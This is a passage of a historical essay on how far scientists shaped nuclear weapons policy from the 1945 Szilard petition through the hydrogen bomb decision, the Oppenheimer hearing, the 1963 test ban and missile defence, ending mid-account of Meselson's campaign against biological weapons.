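Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition to Truman. The 3 July version, in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked him to rule out atomic bombs altogether in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, and Szilard sent copies to Los Alamos and to Oak Ridge, the uranium works in Tennessee. The *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* noted that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' immoral acts, and argued that the project's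 scientists would have less excuse for silence. Szilard does not seem to have expected to succeed. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, quotes him as accepting that scientists could not stop the bomb's use and wanting them on record against it.

Szilard never submitted that version. He softened it to attract more support, and on 17 July, the day after Trinity, he and 69 colleagues signed the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They conceded that atomic attacks might well be effective, but noted that they had feared a German bomb and Germany had surrendered. They wrote that a country that set the precedent of using atomic bombs for destruction might open "an era of devastation" and would weaken the moral position it needed to bring such weapons under control. They asked Truman not to use the bomb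 unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding.

The final petition sought a much weaker limit than a ban or the demonstration Franck proposed. Ord faults the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied demand for surrender of 26 July, for omitting the warning of a new weapon that Szilard had asked for. But the final petition asks for surrender terms, not a warning about the bomb. The Declaration did offer terms, which Japan did not accept. Szilard could have replied that they were not detailed enough, particularly since they omitted an earlier draft's promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Even so, Truman could have read the petition, agreed with most of it and bombed Hiroshima anyway.

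The petition's signers ranged from Eugene Wigner and an assistant director of the laboratory to junior chemists and research assistants. Franck, Rabinowitch and Seaborg, who had all worked on the June report, did not sign. At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until military authorities stopped it, saying it implied that the project had a usable bomb.

Nobody circulated Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Teller had meant to, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in that kind of politics. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened, but his account may be slightly self-serving, since he had suggested that month that using the bomb could help the cause of peace.

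Accounts disagree about who kept the petition from Truman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it through the Army. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who sent it to Groves through his deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant marked it secret and filed it. Ord says instead that the petition went through Byrnes, the "soon-to-be secretary of state", who opposed it. Ord seems to confuse the petition with an earlier memorandum by Szilard, which the museum treats separately. Byrnes turned down the memorandum in the spring, before he took office, but he was already Secretary of State by the time Szilard finished the petition.

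The National Archives holds the petition in the files of Harrison and another of Stimson's aides, which fits the museum's account that it stopped in Stimson's office. Burr also concludes that Truman, who had left for Europe, never saw it. The order to bomb Japan is dated 25 July, at least a week before the petition reached the War Department.

On 4 July 1945, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser looking for grounds to act against Szilard, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows. Somebody later drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when their employment had ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used these lists to retaliate.

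### Shut out, divided or too late

Officials shut the scientists out, but that explains only part of their failure. Groves delayed the petition until it could not matter, and secrecy had already limited the number of people who knew enough to sign it. Bush's 1941 instruction to leave policy alone had also deprived the scientists of years in which to prepare their case. But exclusion doesn't explain why the Franck Report failed. Officials asked four eminent physicists for their opinion of its main proposal, a demonstration, and its arguments reached Stimson. Bard also failed to change the decision, even though he sat on the Interim Committee.

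Division among the scientists explains more of the failure. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton told officials that science offered no alternative to bombing a city, and the officials had little reason to prefer Franck's view to that of the men who ran the laboratories. Most of the Chicago scientists who voted were also willing to see full use of the bomb in the end.

The scientists were also divided by how much work they had left. According to the CERN Courier, the Chicago laboratory had largely solved its main problems by then and had time to think about the future, while Los Alamos was still working at full stretch. The scientists most inclined to object therefore had little work left to withhold, and those whose work the Army still needed were mostly trying to finish the bomb.

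The scientists' best chance of changing how the bomb was used was probably for the Panel to support a demonstration, because the Interim Committee had asked them about it and Stimson could hardly have ignored four of his own advisers. But he could have overruled them, and by June a demonstration would have meant changing a plan that was well under way.

Historians disagree about how firmly that plan bound Truman. According to Burr's summary, Gar Alperovitz and Sherwin think he made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare, while Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans". In an interview of about 1963, Groves similarly denied that the President had ever written a formal order to drop the bomb on a given place after a given date. Wellerstein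 warns that Groves's recollections are self-justifying, but the dates support him here, because the Army had its base and its target country before anyone in Chicago wrote to Stimson.

People with authority could still change the plan. Stimson kept Kyoto off the target list, and on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The scientists had no such authority, so they had to persuade Stimson or Truman to reverse the plan. Neither man had much reason to do so while the scientists' own representatives endorsed it.

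## How much say did scientists have over nuclear weapons after the war?

After Hiroshima, physicists could say publicly what they had built and lobby Congress like anyone else. Over roughly the next fifteen years, they helped put atomic energy under a civilian agency but got almost nothing else they asked for.

### A civilian commission and a secrecy law

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It proposed a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving officers to fill these posts, and set long prison terms for security breaches. May held one day of hearings and reopened them only after scientists protested.

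The scientists split much as they had in June. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the War Department's bill, while Szilard and many of the younger staff at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos fought it because they thought it would leave the Army in charge and make normal research impossible. The opponents formed local associations, joined them into what became the Federation of American Scientists, and went to Washington to see congressmen and reporters. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission. Truman had at first supported the War Department's bill but switched to McMahon's, and on 1 August 1946 he signed it as the Atomic Energy Act. The act gave the plants, the fissile material and the weapons to five full-time civilian commissioners.

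This is one of the clearer cases of scientists changing a government's plan, because the plan they opposed is on record and had the President's support. But the scientists had allies. Some of Truman's staff disliked a commission that Truman would have had trouble controlling, and McMahon wanted the subject for his own committee.

The campaigners did much worse on secrecy. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and senators tightened the bill. The final Act defined practically all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power as "restricted data". Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the commission released it, and a person who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Michael Falcone, in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues,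 2023), notes that the American state had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s. The secrecy that Szilard had chosen in 1940 was now a permanent legal requirement, and scientists who wanted to warn the public about the next weapon would have to ask the government's permission first.

### Who held the bombs

The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the stockpile on 1 January 1947, and only the President could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces. Custody was the part of civilian control that most directly affected use, since the Air Force could not get a complete bomb without the commission's cooperation. The arrangement was practical because crews inserted the fissile cores of early bombs shortly before use. The commission could keep the cores while the Air Force trained with the casings and explosives.

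In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the military custody of the country's nuclear weapons. Truman refused, telling Forrestal's party that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. By the Pentagon's later count, the United States had 13 nuclear weapons at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948.

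Truman began to give way after the Korean War started in June 1950. That summer he let the Air Force take bombs without cores to bases overseas. In April 1951, with Chinese troops fighting in Korea, he had the commission give the Air Force the cores for nine bombs. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, calls this "a break in civilian custody of weapons". The stockpile had 438 weapons by the end of that year, so civilians still held nearly all of it. From 1953 Eisenhower approved much larger transfers, at first mainly for forces abroad and at sea. Later in the decade manufacturers began sealing the core inside the bomb, so the commission could no longer keep the cores separately. By the end of 1960 there were more than 18,000 weapons, most of them in military hands. President Lyndon Johnson transferred the last finished weapons in 1967.

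The armed forces argued that they might not get the cores in time if the Soviet Union attacked first, and this argument became harder to rebut as the Soviet arsenal grew. The scientists who had campaigned in 1945 had little part in the later debate. Truman's refusal in 1948 seems to have come mostly from his horror of the bomb, which he had expressed to his cabinet after Nagasaki. The Act gave civilians custody but set no conditions for transferring it to the military, so each president could decide whether to hand over the weapons.

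### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch's version

Many of the campaigning scientists thought the international problem mattered more than the domestic one. Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946, hoping to raise a million dollars for public education. Its members argued that other countries would rediscover the bomb, that there was no defence against it, and that only international control could prevent an atomic war.

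By then scientists had written most of an official American plan. In January 1946 the government set up a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department to decide what to propose at the United Nations. Acheson appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, a public administrator who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member and wrote much of its report, which the State Department published on 28 March.

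The consultants concluded that a treaty backed only by inspectors would fail, because a government that owned a reactor or uranium plant could use it to make weapons whenever it liked. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all fissile material and control every step from mining to finished fuel. The Authority would release small amounts to countries for peaceful work. The United States would share what it knew and eventually give up its monopoly, in return for an agreement that nobody would make more bombs. In theory, a country that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a mine or plant from the Authority, which everyone would notice.

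Truman broadly accepted the report but chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it. Baruch added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and insisted on unrestricted inspection inside the Soviet Union. He also made clear that the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked. Neither Acheson nor Lilienthal accepted his changes.

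Baruch presented the plan in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first outlaw and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans were still armed, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no means of checking on anyone. At the end of the year ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further.

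Baruch's additions gave Moscow easy grounds for refusal, but they probably weren't decisive. In the same roundtable, Rindzevičiūtė thinks the Soviet Union was very unlikely to accept international control at this stage, and cites historians who stress Stalin's paranoia. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the original report would also have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines. The scientists had persuaded their own government to adopt most of their plan, which was more than Bohr managed, but they had no influence over the Soviet government, which also had to agree.

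### From supporters to opponents of the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the "Super", fuses light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. An ordinary atomic bomb supplies the heat to start the reaction. The main fuel, a form of hydrogen called deuterium, is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion.

Many of the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had earlier recommended it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that hardly any of the leading figures kept to one position. In June 1945 the Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, which also saw no alternative to bombing Japan, put fusion weapons first in its advice on future research. Later that year Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence turned against the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds, but by 1947 Oppenheimer and Fermi were supporting work on it again.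 Edward Teller was the most consistent. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if the weapon was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years.

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the question urgent. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to his colleagues that the United States had lost its absolute superiority and needed a "quantum jump" to regain it. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he also spoke to Admiral Sidney Souers, who was close to Truman. Souers found that the President seemed to know nothing about the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, but was immediately interested and wanted Strauss to bring the issue to the White House quickly.

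The scientists who wanted a hydrogen bomb acted quickly. On 6 October Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist, warned Lawrence that the Soviets might try to overtake the Americans by going straight to a hydrogen bomb. Lawrence recruited the physicist Luis Alvarez, and that evening the two set off for Los Alamos, where they consulted Teller. Nobody there yet knew how to make the weapon work, or whether it could. But Teller pointed out that it would probably need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and that Lawrence could press for a reactor to produce the tritium. By 10 October Lawrence and Alvarez had seen commission staff and Pentagon officials and had lunched with McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Lilienthal found their enthusiasm distasteful. Lawrence then asked Kenneth Nichols, formerly Groves's deputy, to help get the Joint Chiefs of Staff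 to declare a military need for the weapon.

On 21 October 1949, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant about the proposed hydrogen bomb. He wasn't sure "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart". He was more worried that Congress and the military had seized on it as the answer to the Soviet atomic bomb. He also conceded that it would be "folly to oppose exploration of this weapon".

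### The advisers' report of October 1949

The 1946 Act had given scientists a formal role through a committee of nine advisers, whom the President appointed. Oppenheimer chaired it. Eight members met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had sent a cautious letter in which he leaned reluctantly towards building the hydrogen bomb.

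The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted more fissile material, more atomic bombs for battlefield use, and work on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. Its members therefore did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. They gave the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, a better than even chance of working within five years if the country made a concerted effort, but warned that only building and exploding the device would show whether it worked. This meant the country could not really make the usual compromise of studying a weapon before deciding whether to have it.

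All eight thought it wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment, but they explained themselves in two annexes.

| | Majority annex | Minority annex |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Oppenheimer, Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley | Fermi, Rabi |
| Moral judgment | The Super "might become a weapon of genocide" | It is "an evil thing considered in any light" |
| What the United States should do | Renounce it without conditions | Declare that starting the programme would be wrong, and invite other countries to join in a pledge |
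| If the Soviets build one anyway | An American Super would not have deterred them from building it, and atomic bombs are enough for retaliation | Instruments would probably detect a test, and atomic bombs are enough for retaliation |

Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language than the other committee members, but their position was more conditional. The committee's joint report describes some members who wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet reply to a proposal, and those can only be Fermi and Rabi. Their own annex links the commitment to the proposal more loosely. In it, they called the programme wrong in itself and said it would be "appropriate" to propose the pledge at the same time. They also saw that a ban on an untested weapon could be checked from outside by watching for the test, which made it much easier to police than Baruch's plan. Governments relied on similar detection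 when they signed the test ban of 1963.

In both versions, the advisers asked the country to prevent the invention of the hydrogen bomb rather than limit how it might use a finished one. They thought the bomb had no limited use, because a weapon able to devastate hundreds of square miles could only be for killing civilians. The majority also argued that mankind would be better off without any demonstration that such a weapon worked. After 1945, the advisers had good reason to expect that a government with a proven weapon would want to keep it.

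### How Truman decided

The advice got further than any protest of 1945. In November the commissioners sent Truman *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), in which three of the five recommended against the weapon. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. All five accepted that the Soviets could probably develop one about as quickly as the Americans, whereas Oppenheimer's majority had doubted that they would manage it within a decade. The commissioners also thought an all-out programme needed the support of the scientific community, and might not get it unless leading scientists agreed with the policy.

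The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. They thought American restraint would not stop anyone else, and that the military considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral and social objections. They also wanted the matter kept at the highest level of secrecy, while the scientific advisers had asked to declassify enough for the President to explain a refusal in public. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* dates a long *New York Times* article on the weapon to 18 January 1950, less than two weeks before the decision. The opponents therefore had little chance to repeat the public campaign of 1945.

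Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. When they met on 31 January, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and approved the programme within minutes. His announcement, printed in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), made the decision sound routine. In it, he presented the hydrogen bomb as one more part of the commission's existing weapons work, which would go on until countries agreed on a satisfactory plan for international control.

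Officials knew that a programme to find out whether the weapon worked might prejudge other decisions. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of strategy that Truman ordered the same day, quoted a warning that the feasibility work might do this to the "more fundamental decisions". The commission also lost some independence. Truman had told it to set the programme's scale and pace jointly with the Defense Department, as Acting Defense Secretary William Foster recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

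The scientists who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb lost despite having an official committee through which to object. All eight members at its October meeting opposed the programme, and most of the commissioners agreed. The opponents lost mainly because the decision depended on what the Soviet Union would do, a question on which Truman had no particular reason to defer to physicists, and because other eminent physicists were telling Congress and the Pentagon what they wanted to hear. The opponents' refusal to work on the bomb had limited effect because Teller and Lawrence were eager to start.

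Some scientists refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, turned down Teller's invitation to return full time. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists called on the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. This would have limited the weapon's use, and it was a much smaller request than the October report's, but Truman made no such promise. After the Korean War began, Bethe began working on the weapon himself. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that could work, and Oppenheimer, who later called it "technically sweet", dropped his opposition too.

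### Would the advisers' policy have been dangerous?

Truman's supporters could argue that restraint would have given Stalin a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested this argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by asking what would have happened if the United States had followed its advisers and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway.

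The Americans exploded their first true hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, with a force of ten million tons of TNT. The Soviets tested a smaller, partly fusion device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested the 1953 device if there had been no American hydrogen bomb programme. By then the United States would have had a fission bomb of 500,000 tons, probably at least as powerful as the Soviet device. The shock of the Soviet test would have led the Americans to start a crash programme, with better computers and more data than in 1950. York estimates that it would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956, so both countries would have had a true hydrogen bomb at about the same time. He thinks it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the American test to spur them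 and perhaps give them clues.

I find no major flaw in York's argument about safety, though he knew the Soviet test dates, which Truman could not have known. The benefits are more doubtful.

York thinks the chance that delay would have led to an agreement under Eisenhower and Khrushchev was much less than even, but he considers such an agreement worth a small risk. The majority's hope of setting an example looks even weaker. Both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity.

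### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide and an early champion of the Super, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets. Strauss, now chairman of the commission, suspended his security clearance in December, and Nichols, now its general manager, signed the list of charges.

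Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and the false account he gave Army security officers in 1943 of an approach on behalf of the Soviets. The last charge was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and included a claim that he had discouraged others from working on it after Truman's decision. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* includes an exchange in which the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read out the majority's sentence from the 1949 report that a super bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer had to agree that the sentence opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

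The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract ran out. They cited his associations and "defects" of character, and said they were not judging his opinions on the weapon. Henry Smyth, who had voted against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, dissented.

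Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, and a government may reasonably care about that. But the commission already knew most of the story when it cleared him in 1947. The main change since then was that he had given unwelcome advice and made enemies of Strauss and Borden. Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen* quotes a letter Teller wrote to Strauss that July, regretting that he had implied a man's opinion could make him a security risk. Robb talked Teller out of publishing an explanation.

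Rabi told the board that if officials didn't want Oppenheimer's advice, they could simply stop consulting him (transcript quoted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The government always had that easier option, which shows how little protection an adviser had. The hearing also penalized Oppenheimer publicly. It is hard to know how many other scientists kept quiet as a result, since people seldom record advice they decide not to give.

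In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision, finding that the commission had broken its own rules. For example, the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and Robb had seen secret files that the defence was not allowed to see.

### Sakharov and Khrushchev

Soviet weapons scientists had no Congress to lobby and no free press, and in the 1940s they showed little wish to object. Rindzevičiūtė describes them as deeply invested in matching the Americans, and writes that later, in the 1960s, dissidents such as Sakharov called for abolishing nuclear weapons.

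Sakharov began with a narrower concern, the harm from test explosions. He calculated that fallout from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill thousands of people. In 1958 he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, to ask Nikita Khrushchev to call off a new round of tests, but Khrushchev refused. In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of leaders and scientists that the Soviet Union would end its pause in testing, and Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans more than the Soviets. Khrushchev answered over dinner, in front of everyone, that scientists should make bombs and leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and in October his team exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons.

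The next year Sakharov tried to stop a test that he thought duplicated another laboratory's. He appealed to the minister in charge and then telephoned Khrushchev, who promised to have a colleague look into it. The device exploded before anyone had reconsidered the test, and Sakharov wept at his desk.

Sakharov could reach the head of government more directly than Szilard ever had, and in these years he was punished less for objecting than Oppenheimer was. The state gave him its highest civilian honour for the third time in 1962, and he kept his clearance until 1968, when his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. As long as he objected in private, Khrushchev could ignore him without consequence. American scientists could recruit senators and newspapers, and they defeated the War Department's bill that way in 1946. But secrecy kept most of these allies out of the debate over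 whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and the scientists' advice had no more effect on Truman than Sakharov's appeals had on Khrushchev.

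## When did scientists later succeed in limiting weapons?

In July 1961 Khrushchev told Sakharov to leave politics to the politicians. Two years later Khrushchev agreed to ban the kind of test that Sakharov had been trying to stop. By 1975 American presidents had also accepted limits that scientists had campaigned for on missile defences, biological weapons and herbicides. Each time, other pressures were pushing governments the same way, so it takes some work to separate the scientists' influence from the rest.

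These agreements restricted testing, deployment or possession, but none set rules for when a government could fire a nuclear weapon. Only the herbicide campaign ended the use of a weapon in an ongoing war.

### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The wind carried its fallout in a direction nobody had predicted, over the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat. The physicist von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer* that American officials hushed up what had happened to the islanders but could not hide what had happened to the boat's crew. The crew returned to Japan suffering from radiation sickness, and one of them died.

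About half the radioactivity from the largest tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly all over the world. In St Louis, volunteers collected 320,000 baby teeth, and researchers found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. Sakharov and the American chemist Linus Pauling each pointed out that the tests also produced radioactive carbon, which would persist for thousands of years, and estimated that it would eventually do serious harm to millions of people. Secrecy had kept most Americans out of the argument over the hydrogen bomb, but officials could not classify the findings about strontium in children's teeth.

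Scientists campaigned in public and in private. In 1957 Pauling and his allies got 11,000 scientists to sign a petition to end nuclear testing in the atmosphere, and three years later a Senate subcommittee summoned him to ask whether Communists had helped. The private effort began with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others called on scientists of all countries to meet and assess the danger of weapons of mass destruction. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian industrialist, paid for a meeting in July 1957 in his birthplace, Pugwash, Nova Scotia. It became the first of the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists could talk off the record. Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, was their first secretary general.

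In the summer of 1958, governments from both blocs sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be policed. After seven weeks the experts agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations, plus some ships, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. Their agreement helped start formal negotiations and a pause in testing that lasted nearly three years. But new data from underground tests in Nevada soon suggested that the network would confuse more explosions with earthquakes than the experts had thought. The physicist Albert Latter also calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavern. Inspectors would therefore have to check doubtful signals on site. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev offered three at most. The attempt to ban all tests failed over this difference.

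Other countries could detect tests above ground from the fallout, so inspectors were unnecessary. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty (also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty), which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

The leaders banned the tests that people feared and that instruments could detect, and they relied on scientists' work for both. A sceptic could give most of the credit to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, after which both leaders wanted some kind of agreement. Both countries had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and the campaigners had not invented the partial ban, which Eisenhower had proposed to Khrushchev in 1959 and Khrushchev had refused. The crisis probably explains why the treaty came in 1963, but it had nothing to do with fallout.

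The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The United States conducted more than 800 of its roughly 1,030 tests underground, most of them after 1963. Its stockpile grew from about 28,000 warheads that year to just over 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. With the fallout gone, the public also had less reason to follow the laboratories' work. A panel of presidential science advisers studied the safety of underground tests and recommended publishing its report, but according to *Toward an Open Advisory System* the White House kept it secret, probably to avoid helping critics.

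Scientists helped remove the obstacle of inspection only in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and Ronald Reagan declined to join him. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, then suggested to von Hippel that an outside group check that the tests had stopped. By July 1986, American seismologists backed by an environmental charity were operating a station near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, Velikhov, von Hippel and two colleagues also broke a deadlock over how to measure the size of underground explosions. They proposed that each country explode a bomb while teams from both countries measured it using both disputed methods, and the governments did this in 1988.

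Congress imposed a moratorium on American testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the military case for new warheads had become much weaker. Countries began signing a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996. Von Hippel counted 177 ratifications in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2024, but the treaty had not come into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States, had not done so.

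### Missile defence

In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed rockets officially meant to destroy incoming Chinese missiles. His science advisers had told him that an enemy could easily get round it and that the Soviets would respond by building more missiles. But Richard Nixon was claiming that the Soviets were ahead in missile defence, and an election was coming. Time's *The ABM* attributed the decision at least as much to domestic politics as to foreign threats.

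Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two of the government's senior advisers, took the argument to the public in the March 1968 issue of *Scientific American*. They explained that any country able to build an intercontinental missile could also equip it with decoys and other devices to confuse or blind the defender's radar. Above the atmosphere, no air slows a light decoy balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the defender may have to shoot at both.

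This might have remained a dispute among specialists if the Army had not chosen sites in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. The long-range interceptors could not home in on a target, so they carried warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nearby residents worried about accidents. *Stopping Sentinel* attributes the system's defeat mainly to these residents, with scientists informing the opposition and helping to organise it.

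In March 1969 President Nixon moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard, though the National Security Archive finds that its purposes were essentially the same. Within a week the Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed the new version too. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings where both critics and officials testified. Some officials misused the confidential advice they had received. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) quote Sidney Drell, a physicist on a committee that had reviewed Safeguard, who complained that the Pentagon's head of research had credited the committee with recommendations it never made.

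That August the Senate divided equally on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. A news report quoted in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* compared the 51 to 50 result to the House's one-vote approval of Roosevelt's draft law in 1941. Scientists were as divided over Safeguard as they had been over the bomb in 1945, and *Time* thought that many responsible scientists made a cogent case for deployment. Division among scientists had helped officials in 1945, but in 1969 it helped the dissenters, because a senator whose constituents were already angry needed only a respectable reason to vote no.

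A treaty also required Soviet agreement, and Soviet leaders were at first reluctant to limit missile defences. From the mid-1960s, American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that building defences leads the other side to build larger offensive forces. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, organised the study group with Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy that credited the talks with helping to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, though he was not a neutral judge because he had helped to run them.

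The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed each country one site with 100 interceptors. Nixon had wanted twelve sites. After the narrow Senate vote on Safeguard, his administration could see that Congress might not pay for them, so it used Safeguard as a bargaining chip to obtain a limit on Soviet defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the treaty's creators and supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability between the two sides, and advantage over the other side, three purposes that usually conflict. The scientists had argued mainly for stability. Garwin, Bethe and their colleagues can therefore take more credit for the narrowness of the Senate vote than for the treaty.

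Limiting missile defences did not limit offensive missiles. Both countries had already developed missiles carrying several warheads, partly because they expected to have to overwhelm defences, and each was on its way to having 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles. The only American defence site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to deactivate it.

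The treaty allowed either country to leave at six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew the following June. The scientists' argument had helped to persuade one administration, but a later president could drop the treaty without answering that argument. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* points out that the two countries still quickly negotiated deep cuts in their long-range warheads in 2002. This seems to count against the prediction that defences provoke build-ups, although the United States had hardly any missile defence for Russia to worry about at the time.

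### Biological weapons

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, took a summer job at the government's new arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick, where the Army worked on biological weapons. A colonel showed him a seven-storey building for making anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson, interviewed at 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, recalled realising that a very cheap strategic weapon was the last thing the United States should want. As long as strategic weapons were expensive, few other countries could afford them.

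Meselson thought this argument from American self-interest was unanswerable, but he still had to get it to a president. He had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The petition did not persuade President Johnson to give up the weapons. Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger was a friend of Meselson's and worked in the building next to his at Harvard. When they ran into each other at the airport in Boston, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

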